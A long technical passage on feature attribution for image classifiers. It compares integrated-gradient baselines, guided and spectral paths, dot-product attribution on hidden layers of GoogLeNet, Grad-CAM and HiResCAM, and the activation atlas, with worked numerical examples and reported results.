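Choosing the baseline whose map looks best is also unreliable, because a map can look sensible without showing what the network uses. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after changing the brightness of each image's top left corner to encode the digit. The network was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, produced a map that looked like a sensible explanation because it traced the digit. The map averaged over baselines drawn from the training images highlighted the corner. Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline.

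### Expected gradients

Averaging over training images is the method of Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, who call it expected gradients:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Here x′ is a random training image and α a random number between 0 and 1. In practice, a program draws one of each, computes the gradient at the mixture of the input image and x′, multiplies it by the difference between them, and averages the results over many draws. This avoids computing a full set of integrated gradients for every baseline. Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use during training, so that they could penalise networks for undesirable scores, such as scores that differ sharply between neighbouring pixels. A single draw per image at each training step was enough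 for this.

The expected gradients sum to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. For g at (3, 4), suppose the baselines (0, 0) and (3, 0) are equally likely. Each pixel's expected gradient is the average of its scores for the two baselines, which is 1.5 for the first pixel and −3 for the second. These sum to −1.5, which equals 1 − (0 + 5)/2. The first pixel now has a nonzero score because its value differs from the one in the baseline (0, 0).

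Averaging doesn't always remove the blind spot. In a linear model the gradient is a constant wᵢ, so the expected gradient is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and that pixel's average value. A pixel at its average value scores 0, as it would if the average image were the only baseline. In a nonlinear network the gradient varies between baselines, so the terms may not cancel.

Erion and colleagues tested expected gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether the scores identify the important features. The method beat integrated gradients on 17 of the measures, but by less than 5% on 16 of those. The data weren't images, so the result is weak evidence about photographs. Expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients for its scores to add up to the right total.

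### Adding a constant to every image

Another problem with a zero baseline is that the meaning of zero depends on how the pixels are encoded. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* with two networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained the first, which has three layers of 1,024 ReLU units, on images where black is 0 and white is 1. They made the second by copying the first and adjusting it to accept images where black is −1 and white is 0.

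The adjustment affects only the constant terms, or biases, in the first layer. A unit in that layer computes w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels and b is the bias. If we add the same vector m to every image, the weighted sum grows by w·m, and subtracting w·m from the bias cancels the change:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All later layers then receive the same values as before, so the two networks give identical outputs for corresponding images, and both were 98.3% accurate. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanations should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

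If F₁ is the first network and F₂ the second, then F₂(x + m) = F₁(x), and we can work out what happens to each method:

- **Gradient.** The two functions have the same slopes at corresponding points, so the gradient map does not change.
- **Gradient times input.** The score becomes (xᵢ + mᵢ) × ∂F₁/∂xᵢ, which differs from the old one by mᵢ × ∂F₁/∂xᵢ. With m = −1 for every pixel, white strokes now have the value 0 and always score 0, while the black background, which used to score 0, gets minus its gradient.
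- **Integrated gradients with a baseline that moves with the data.** The new baseline is x′ + m. The difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, and every point on the line has moved by m, so the gradients and the scores stay the same.
- **Integrated gradients with the baseline fixed at zero.** The line now runs from 0 to x + m in the new encoding. In the old encoding, this is the line from −m to x. The scores are those that the first network would give with −m as its baseline, and for m = −1 that is a white image.

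The network g is a numerical example of the same pattern. Subtracting 1 from both pixels changes the input from (3, 4) to (2, 3), and the adjusted network, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), still outputs 1.

| Method | Scores before the shift | Scores after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 6, −4 | 4, −3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moves to (−1, −1) | 3, −2 | 3, −2 |
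| Integrated gradients, baseline stays at (0, 0) | 3, −2 | 4, −3 |

In an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, integrated gradients gave identical maps for the original and shifted inputs with a black baseline, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, but different maps with a zero baseline. SmoothGrad was as sensitive to the shift as the method whose maps it averaged.

The black baseline also failed when the shift added to the images was a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number. A baseline set to the lowest pixel value is still uniform, but the shift turns the original black image into a checkerboard. The checkerboard then appeared in the attribution map, and a shift built from a drawing of a cat could likewise make a cat appear in the map for a digit.

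*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) disputes the fairness of this comparison because the black baseline moved with the data while the zero baseline did not. It reports that moving the zero baseline as well restores the original explanation, even for a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. The derivation above shows why this must happen for any m. Integrated gradients is therefore consistent as long as the baseline stays the same image, and the failure comes from keeping the baseline at 0 after the shift has changed which image 0 represents. The user can't make the same correction to gradient times input, because it has no baseline to move.

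The warning still matters in practice because software often uses zero as the default baseline, and the user may not know whether zero encodes black, the mean colour or something else. Kindermans and colleagues add that a person can see a checkerboard or a cat in an image's attribution map, but might not notice a similar distortion in an explanation of audio or text.

### The baseline as part of the question

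Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, argue that maps made with different baselines can disagree without being wrong, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. Their example is a network that estimates the global average temperature from a map of one year's surface temperatures. It was trained to ignore natural fluctuations, and it estimated 15.4°C for 2022 in one climate simulation. They applied integrated gradients to this estimate with several baselines.

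With a map of zeros as the baseline, the network's output was almost 0°C, so the scores accounted for the difference between that and 2022's 15.4°C. The zone between 55° south and 55° north, which stores much of the planet's heat, contributed most. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, the output was 14.1°C, and the scores accounted for 1.3°C of warming. The Himalayas, which had contributed little with the zero baseline, now stood out, as did eastern Asia and parts of the oceans. Much of the deep tropics no longer did. A baseline from the end of the century made most scores negative, because 2022 was 2.6°C cooler than that baseline.

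*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) supports this view with the three-variable Lorenz model of chaotic flow, whose known equations made it possible to compute correct values for three quantities: the local sensitivity, the sensitivity multiplied by the input, and the sensitivity integrated from a baseline. The sizes of a method's scores correlated strongly with the quantity it was meant to estimate (0.86 to 0.99, leaving out one variant of LRP) but weakly with the others (0.19 to 0.33). Much of the disagreement between methods thus came from estimating different quantities. However, a network with three inputs is a far easier case than an image classifier, and the paper warns that a line between two realistic states can pass through states that never occur.

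For classifiers, Mamalakis and colleagues think one neutral baseline should be enough, because the list of classes already supplies the alternatives. Others deliberately use an informative baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline to explain why a network finds a tumour in a microscope slide. The scores then show what distinguishes this slide from healthy tissue, which is closer to what a pathologist wants to know than a comparison with an array of zeros.

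This defence works for a researcher who chooses a baseline for a reason and reports it, but it does not help someone who sees only the heatmap or justify using a zero baseline by default. It also concerns only the baseline and the input, while the scores depend on the gradients along the line between them.

### Noise from the images in between

Training constrains a network's behaviour on images like those in the training data. Sarpong and Commey point out that the line from a zero baseline starts outside this set of images, where the gradients can be almost anything. With a noise baseline, the images along the line look like photographs covered in static, and with expected gradients they look like double exposures. The attribution scores include the gradients from all these images.

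The saturation experiment of Miglani and colleagues showed that completeness does not prevent the resulting noise. Suppose the derivatives for two pixels at some point on the line are 100 and −100, and both pixels are brightening at the same rate. Their effects cancel, so the output doesn't change, but one pixel gains a large positive score and the other an equally large negative one.

Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found this pattern in a real classifier, where the gradient was about ten times as large as the rate at which the output changed along the line. For one photograph, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the line, but the gradients stayed large. These irrelevant gradients often did not cancel out over the whole line, because gradients at different points tended to be correlated. Their explanation for the large gradients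 is that images very close to the line can have much higher or lower class scores, so the line runs along steep slopes without going up or down them.

### Guided Integrated Gradients

Kapishnikov and colleagues respond by choosing a different path, which depends on the network. It starts at the baseline and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph, select the 10% with the smallest derivatives, ignoring sign.
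3. Move these pixels toward their final values and leave the rest unchanged.
4. Add to the score of each moved pixel its derivative multiplied by the distance it moved.
5. Repeat until the image matches the photograph.

A pixel with a large derivative changes later, when its derivative may have shrunk. The scores still sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline. However, the method doesn't satisfy linearity, because the path depends on the network. It is also slower for a single image because each step depends on the one before, so the gradients can't be computed in parallel.

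The images along this path can look very unnatural, with some pixels fully lit and others still black. To limit this, the user can make the path pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line. More anchors bring the result closer to ordinary integrated gradients.

Kapishnikov and colleagues used two main measures. The first measures how well the scores predict which pixels human annotators marked as the object or, in the retinal images, as disease. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second reveals only the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how quickly the network's confidence in the class recovers.

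| Method | Match with annotations, ImageNet | Match with annotations, retinal images | Regained confidence, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.643 | 0.371 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.801 | 0.431 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 | 0.516 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 | 0.546 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.837 | 0.739 |

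The ImageNet figures are for Inception v2. The guided path does better than the straight line on photographs, but without anchors it does worse than an edge detector on retinal images. Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the channels of a hidden layer, scores higher than either path on ImageNet.

The first measure shows only whether a map covers the object. The edge detector doesn't use the network, yet it comes within 0.045 of integrated gradients on ImageNet. The second measure does test the network, but on partly hidden images.

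The best baseline also depended on the type of image. For ordinary integrated gradients, averaging over two random baselines instead of using a black one raised the match on ImageNet from 0.655 to 0.689, but lowered it on retinal images from 0.833 to 0.791.

A third test used closed paths, which start from a photograph, pass through two random points and return. The average score over all such paths is zero for every pixel, because each path has a reverse that cancels it. On 10,000 random paths with an Inception network, the guided method's squared error was about a quarter that of integrated gradients. However, the error is not scaled by the overall size of the scores, so the guided method's lower error may partly reflect that it is designed to keep scores small.

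### Spectral Integrated Gradients

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a path that depends only on the baseline and the photograph. The path adds the photograph's broad structure first and its fine detail later, on the theory that fine detail causes erratic gradients when it appears too early.

The method subtracts the baseline from the photograph and treats each colour channel of the difference as a table of numbers. Singular value decomposition splits each table into a sum of patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and its singular value, σᵢ, measures its strength. The strongest patterns usually capture large shapes, and the weakest capture texture and noise.

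Each pattern then fades in over its own part of the path. With σ₁ as the strength of the strongest pattern and ω as a setting for how much the fades overlap, pattern i starts at

sᵢ = (1 − ω) × (1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and reaches full strength at sᵢ + ω. Kim and colleagues use ω = 0.4. The strongest pattern therefore fades in over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong between 30% and 70%, and the faintest ones over the last 40%. If ω is 1, all the patterns grow together and the path is the usual straight line. At each of 200 steps, the program rebuilds the image and computes the gradient, then multiplies it by the change in each pixel to the next step. The sum of these products is the pixel's score. This took 1.21 seconds per image, against 1.05 for integrated gradients.

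The main measure combines two tests. One adds pixels in order of their scores and tracks the network's confidence, and the other removes them in the same order. Subtracting the second result from the first gives a number that is high when the top-scoring pixels are both sufficient and necessary for a confident prediction. On ImageNet with Inception v3, the spectral path reached 0.378, compared with 0.303 for the guided path and 0.192 for the straight line. But on flower photographs with ResNet-18, another path method reached 0.275, compared with 0.253 for the spectral path.

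Kim and colleagues also ran a test that avoids showing a network images unlike its training data. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels in CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and trained a new network on the altered images. With half the pixels replaced, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any rival method. The drop shows that the pixels carried information about the class, but it is weaker evidence that the original network used them. Sturmfels and colleagues note that a retrained network can switch to correlated features that the original did not use.

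The decomposition provably gives the best approximation of the difference image for a given number of patterns. Kim and colleagues stress that this justifies the order in which detail appears, but does not guarantee that the scores are faithful to the network. In a pilot study on text, where strong patterns may not carry the main meaning, the spectral order usually did worse than the straight line.

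They also varied the baseline, using ResNet-18 and 500 ImageNet photographs, with the same combined measure:

| Path | Black (zero) baseline | Mean-colour baseline | Blurred baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

The spectral path is the least sensitive to the baseline, but its lead over the straight line shrinks from 0.189 with a black baseline to 0.010 with a blurred one. With the mean colour as the baseline, the guided path does slightly better than the spectral path. In this test, keeping the straight line and replacing the black image with a blurred one therefore gives most of the improvement over standard integrated gradients.

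## Attribution as a dot product of activations and gradients

Integrated gradients and its variants assign scores to pixels, but the same calculation can score the units of a hidden layer. Chris Olah and colleagues argue in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that pixels are poor units for an explanation. A pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and changes with brightness and contrast, and a single pixel has little to do with a class such as "Labrador retriever". With hidden units, a researcher can ask whether floppy-ear detectors contributed to GoogLeNet's choice of "Labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of a certain pixel did.

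The main example Olah and colleagues use is a photograph of a Labrador and a cat. They take the channels of a fairly deep layer, mixed4d, and label each one with a synthetic image that activates it strongly, so the user sees a picture of a floppy ear instead of a channel number. Each channel then gets one attribution score for "Labrador retriever" and another for "tiger cat". The scores show, for instance, that the floppy-ear detector helped classify the image as a Labrador.

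### Estimating the effect of removal

Let h be the activations whose contribution we want to know, such as the 512 activations at one position of the layer mixed4c. The rest of the layer stays fixed. For a small change Δ in these activations, the gradient predicts the new logit of class c:

logit_c(h + Δ) ≈ logit_c(h) + Δ · ∇ₕ logit_c

The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Removing h means setting all its entries to zero, which is the change Δ = −h. Inserting this and rearranging gives

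logit_c(h) − logit_c(0) ≈ h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The left side is the drop in the logit when h is set to zero, and the right side is the dot-product attribution score. This score is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer and summed. Like that method, it treats the gradient as constant from h to zero.

Suppose h has three entries, 4, 2 and 0, and the derivatives of the Labrador logit are 0.5, −0.25 and 3. The products are 2, −0.5 and 0, for a total score of 1.5. The third unit has the largest derivative but contributes nothing because it is inactive. The second unit is active but counts against the class, which a map of the activations alone would not show. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* makes the same point about ResNet-50, another image classifier, and calls these products ActGrad. It also reports that contributions in this network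 occupy fewer positions than activations do, whether they are computed with ActGrad, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad.

Zero is easier to justify as a baseline for activations than for pixels. A ReLU outputs 0 when its pattern is absent or too weak, whereas a pixel value of 0 may be the object's colour. However, a real photograph may never produce a position where all 512 channels are 0.

The gradient depends on the whole image, so the same activations can have different scores in another image. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore averages such scores over many images to find which classes a kind of activation tends to support.

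The same method can explain why the network scored one class above another if we replace the logit with the difference between two logits. Because differentiation is linear, a unit's score for "Labrador retriever rather than tiger cat" is its Labrador score minus its tiger cat score. We can also replace the logit with an activation in a later layer, such as that of the floppy-ear detector. The scores then estimate which earlier detectors caused it to respond. Olah and colleagues use these scores to trace a classification back through several layers.

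### Sums over positions, channels and groups

The method yields one product for every unit in the layer. GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 positions and 1,024 channels, which gives 50,176 products, too many to read one by one. Olah and colleagues sum them in different ways, depending on the question they want to answer.

The table gives invented products for the Labrador logit, with two positions and three channels:

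| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Pointed ear | Sum for the position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog's head | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Cat's head | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Sum for the channel | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The position sums form a saliency map, which shows that the dog's head supports the class and the cat's head counts against it, but not which detectors are responsible. The channel sums give each detector's contribution over the whole image without its location. Both sets of sums add up to the same total.

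A sum can also hide effects that cancel. The fur channel scores 0 in the table, though it mattered at both positions. This cancellation is probably most common in early layers. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* used integrated gradients to compute each channel's contributions in ResNet-50, then summed the positive and negative ones separately. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too, and this correlation weakened with depth.

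Olah and colleagues look for a compromise between thousands of units and sums that discard too much. They arrange the activations in a table with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximate it as the sum of a few groups. Each group is a map over positions multiplied by a list of channel strengths, and neither may contain negative numbers. (The technique is non-negative matrix factorization.) One group might combine the floppy-ear and snout channels around the dog's head. Its score is again a dot product, of the group's activations with the gradient:

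score of a group = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ pᵢⱼ × qₖ × ∂logit_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel k in row i and column j of the grid, pᵢⱼ is the group's strength at that position, and qₖ is its strength in channel k. The group scores add up to the layer's total, except for the contribution of the part of the activations that the approximation leaves out.

The same technique can group other quantities. Olah and colleagues suggest factorizing activations to show what the network detected, gradients to show what would change its behaviour, and attribution scores to show what caused its present behaviour. The groups apply to only one photograph, so they have to be recomputed for each new one.

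### When the sum is exact

The estimate has no error if everything after h is linear. This is the case at GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, mixed5b, where only average pooling and one layer of weighted sums remain. With wₖ as the weight that connects channel k to class c, and b_c as the bias, the logit is

logit_c = b_c + Σₖ wₖ × (1/49) × Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The derivative for each unit is wₖ/49 for every image. Multiplying it by the unit's activation gives the unit's score, which is exactly what the unit adds to the logit. The scores of all units sum to the logit minus its bias, and the total score of any set of units equals how much the logit drops when they are set to zero.

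For earlier layers the total can still be exact, provided that the rest of the network consists of ReLUs, pooling and weighted sums without biases. Call this remainder F. Doubling all the activations in h doubles every weighted sum, every maximum and every positive value that passes through a ReLU, so the output doubles as well. In general, for any positive α,

F(αh) = αF(h)

Differentiating both sides with respect to α gives h · ∇F(αh) = F(h), and at α = 1 this becomes

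h · ∇F(h) = F(h)

The dot product therefore equals the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* states this result for input pixels, and the same argument applies to activations.

Scaling h leaves the same ReLUs switched on, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to h. The average gradient along the line therefore equals the gradient at h, and each unit's activation times its gradient equals its integrated-gradients score with a baseline of zero. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove this equality in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* and use it to compute integrated gradients in a single backward pass.

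The scores can sum exactly to the output even when an individual score differs from the effect of removing its activation. For example, F(h) = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂) has no bias, and at h = (3, 4) the scores are 6 and −4, which sum to the output, 2. Setting h₁ to 0 lowers the output by only 2, although its score is 6.

GoogLeNet does have biases, and in a ReLU network each of them contributes a product of its own. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves that

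F(h) = h · ∇ₕF + b · ∇_bF

where b is the list of all biases after h. The two-pixel network ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) shows how this works. At (3, 4) gradient times input gave a total of 2 for an output of 1, and the missing term is the bias, −1, multiplied by its derivative, 1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) restates the identity for each class separately. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) applies it to the "gazelle" score of a photograph in VGG-16, an older image classifier, and splits the score layer by layer into a share for the activations and a share for the biases. The bias terms belong to no activation in h, so a dot-product map leaves them out.

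Hesse and colleagues measured how much the biases matter. They trained three image classifiers with and without them and compared gradient times input with integrated gradients on the ImageNet validation images:

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average relative difference, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Average relative difference, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
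| Top-5 accuracy, with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Top-5 accuracy, without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |

Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. With biases, the two methods give very different pixel scores. The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral. The gap may well be smaller for a hidden layer, which has fewer biases between it and the logit than the pixels do, but the experiment does not show by how much. Removing the biases lowers accuracy only slightly, but it requires training a new network, so it doesn't help explain the existing GoogLeNet.

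### Interactions between units

The dot product can overstate the effect of removing units, even in a small example. Suppose two units with activations a₁ and a₂ feed into the function F = a₁ × a₂. At (1, 1), the output is 1. The derivative with respect to each activation is the other activation, so the gradient is (1, 1) and the dot product is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Removing both units lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change of only 1.

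For a product of two activations, the gradient at each point (α, α) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is (α, α). Integrated gradients averages it along the path and gives each unit a score of 1/2, so the scores sum correctly to 1. Hesse and colleagues prove that if F(αh) = αᵏF(h) for some k of at least 1, the integrated-gradients scores from zero are the dot-product terms divided by k. For a product of two activations, k is 2, so the scores are half the dot-product terms.

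GoogLeNet does not multiply activations by one another, but a ReLU with a bias can have the same effect. The function ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) outputs 1 if both detectors have the value 1, and 0 if either or both have the value 0, just as the product does. A network could use such a unit to respond only when it finds both a floppy ear and a snout. The opposite arrangement, 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), outputs 1 if at least one of the two is present. The table compares the scores with the actual effects at (1, 1):

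| Function | Dot-product scores | Integrated gradients from zero | Drop if one unit disappears | Drop if both disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ × a₂ | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) (both needed) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂) (one is enough) | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The dot product counts the two detectors' joint effect twice if the network needs both, and gives each detector a score of 0 if either one is enough. The second case is the saturation problem again, but between features instead of brightness levels. A user who saw the two zeros might conclude that the network ignored floppy ears and snouts, even though removing both would eliminate its whole output.

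In all three cases the dot product correctly predicts the effect of removing one unit, and integrated gradients correctly predicts the effect of removing both. This isn't a general rule, as the score of 6 for h₁ showed, but there is some evidence of a similar pattern in real networks. Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on a small classifier of handwritten digits that used a smooth nonlinearity instead of ReLUs. Gradient times input approximated the effects of removing single pixels better than the other gradient-based methods did. For larger sets of features and the interactions among them, they recommend integrated gradients or related methods.

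### The choice of axes

Even when the total is exact, how it is divided among the channels depends on the choice of axes. The activations at one position form a vector, and the channels are just one of many sets of axes that could describe it.

Take h = (3, 1) and the gradient (1, −1). The dot product is 3 − 1 = 2, with a part of 3 for the first channel and −1 for the second. Now use the axes (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are the old ones turned by 45 degrees. To find how far a vector extends along an axis, we take its dot product with that axis:

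| Axes | h along each axis | Gradient along each axis | Parts of the score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two channels | 3 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 2√2 and √2 | 0 and √2 | 0 and 2 | 2 |

The total is the same because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, and the dot product depends only on those. (The total also stays the same under a change to non-perpendicular axes, if we differentiate with respect to the new coordinates.) But the parts are different. The channels seem to give evidence both for and against the class, while the rotated axes show one piece of evidence for it and none against.

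Both descriptions are correct. Suppose h = (3, 1) and the rest of the network computes h₁ − h₂, so the output is 2. Setting the second channel to zero raises the output to 3, which matches its score of −1. Subtracting the component of h along (1, 1)/√2 leaves (1, −1), and the output stays at 2, which matches that direction's score of 0.

The channels are arguably the natural axes, because a ReLU acts on each channel separately. Its output can't be negative, so a network with ReLUs could never produce the activations (1, −1). But many channels have no single meaning. Olah and colleagues found "poly-semantic" units in GoogLeNet, which respond to a mixture of things such as cats and cars, and they suggest rotating the axes to separate them. Even if the score for one of these channels is numerically exact, the user may learn little from it about cats.

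Unlike a ranking of channels, a saliency map made from dot products does not depend on the choice of axes. Each position's score uses the whole activation vector at that position, so describing the channels in a different basis leaves the score unchanged.

### Smoothing the gradient of max pooling

Max pooling distorts maps over positions for layers before GoogLeNet's last max pooling step. The largest activation in each pooling window receives the entire derivative, so if two positions in a window have activations of 5.0 and 4.9, a tiny change in the photograph can move all the credit from one to the other. GoogLeNet's windows also overlap because they are three positions wide and move in steps of two, so some positions belong to four windows and others to only one. Positions in more windows have more chances to receive a derivative, which produces a checkerboard pattern in the map.

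Olah and colleagues replace this rule with a relaxed one, which divides the derivative among all units in the window in proportion to their activations. For a window with four units and an incoming derivative of 1, the two rules give:

| Activation | Ordinary derivative | Relaxed derivative | Ordinary score | Relaxed score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
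| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |

They also cancel the remaining checkerboard. The relaxed map is smoother because a small change in the activations now causes only a small change in the shares.

The relaxed derivatives are not the gradient of GoogLeNet, however, so the proofs of exactness do not apply to them. In the example, the ordinary scores sum to the pooled value, 5, but the relaxed scores sum to 4.2. The relaxed scores also do not match the effect of removing single units. Removing the largest activation would lower the pooled value by 1, from 5 to 4, but the relaxed rule gives that activation a score of 2.5 and the ordinary rule gives it 5. The relaxation makes the map more stable, but it introduces a systematic error and needs more computation. In a PyTorch forum post, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, a user who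 had adapted the original code found it very slow and prone to running out of memory.

### Grad-CAM

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes its score as similar to Grad-CAM, the most widely known method of this kind, but without Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute the gradient of a logit with respect to a convolutional layer, usually the last one. They then average the gradient of each channel over all Z positions:

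mₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂logit_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

This average serves as the weight of the channel. The map adds up the weighted channels at each position and replaces negative sums with zero:

Grad-CAMᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ mₖ × Aᵏᵢⱼ)

The dot product at the same position is

Sᵢⱼ = Σₖ ∂logit_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ × Aᵏᵢⱼ

Apart from the ReLU, Grad-CAM differs from the dot product only in using each channel's average derivative instead of its derivative at each position. The two sums are therefore equal when each channel's derivative is the same at every position. This happens at GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, where every derivative in channel k is wₖ/49. An older method for such networks, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), uses wₖ as the weight, so its map is 49 times larger. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor.

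The ReLU keeps only the positions that support the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative values probably belong to other objects in the image. Leaving out the ReLU raised their error in locating ImageNet objects from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the ReLU also removes the evidence against the class, so the remaining values no longer add up to the logit.

In other networks, the averaging matters. Suppose one channel has the activation 2 at two positions, and the logit is three times the first activation minus the second. The derivatives are 3 and −1, so the dot product is 6 at the first position and −2 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 1 and assigns 2 to both positions, so it highlights the second position as support for the class even though that position lowers the logit.

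Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, recommend leaving out the averaging for this reason. Their method, HiResCAM, computes the dot product at each position. They prove that it is exact, apart from the bias, at the last convolutional layer of any network that ends in a single linear layer. For other layers and architectures they claim no such guarantee. The proof also concerns positions in the layer's grid, and each activation there responds to a large area of the photograph, so it does not say which pixels mattered. (Grad-CAM can even highlight pixels that a network has no access to.)

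A comparison of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM used photographs of 20 kinds of objects and two networks in which the derivative varies between positions. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the actual contributions for every kind of object, but they matched the objects' outlines slightly better than HiResCAM's did. The average overlap was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM in one network, and 29.4% and 28.9% in the other. In a separate test, 42 online workers compared 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had produced each map. For most kinds of objects, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

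The less accurate map therefore looked better to people and scored better on a common numerical measure. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object should never be used to test an explanation. By that standard, Grad-CAM's high match with human annotations in the experiments of Kapishnikov and colleagues is not evidence of its accuracy either.

### Path dependence

Olah and colleagues admit that attribution itself might be "fundamentally flawed", since an output can result from interactions between inputs. Credit is then "path-dependent", meaning that it depends on the order in which the inputs change. For example, the unit ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 once either input falls to 0, so whichever input falls first gets all the credit.

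They reply that path dependence is clearly not a concern between adjacent layers, because the connection is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they believe that path dependence does not dominate, because in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output has been much more consistent than attribution to the input.

The reply about adjacent layers is too strong, because attribution between them is safe only for changes that don't switch any ReLU on or off. For example, ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1) connects adjacent layers through one weighted sum, one bias and one ReLU. The weighted sum is linear, but the unit's output is path-dependent if removing an input switches the ReLU off.

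For distant layers the reply is plausible, since fewer ReLUs and biases lie between mixed4d and the logits than between the pixels and the logits, and at mixed5b the problem disappears. But Olah and colleagues cite only their experience as evidence and give no measurements. They also say that attribution has no clear right answer yet and that another method could easily replace theirs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* describes the products of activations and gradients as "prone to noisy fluctuations" and instead uses integrated gradients with ten steps in the hidden layers.

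## Class attribution in the activation atlas

A dot-product score describes only one photograph, because the gradient depends on the rest of the image. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI averaged these scores over a million photographs to find which classes a feature supports across many images. They arranged the results on an activation atlas, a map of the features that a layer of GoogLeNet detects. They used the atlas to predict that the network would make certain mistakes, and tested these predictions by pasting objects into photographs.

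### Building the atlas

The procedure for one layer has five steps:

1. Run one million random ImageNet training images through the network. From each, take the activation vector at one random position in the layer, avoiding the edges.
2. Place the vectors on a plane with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Draw a grid over the plane and average the vectors in each cell.
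4. For each average, adjust the pixels of a synthetic image until its activations point in nearly the same direction. This image is the cell's icon.
5. For each of the million vectors, compute the dot product with the gradient of every logit, using the photograph the vector came from. Average these scores within each cell, and label the cell with the class that has the highest average.

The last step requires a billion scores because each activation vector needs one for each of the 1,000 classes. A single derivative gives the rates at which all 1,000 logits change as one activation vector grows, and these rates are the dot products. This avoids running a separate backward pass for each class, which would be slow.

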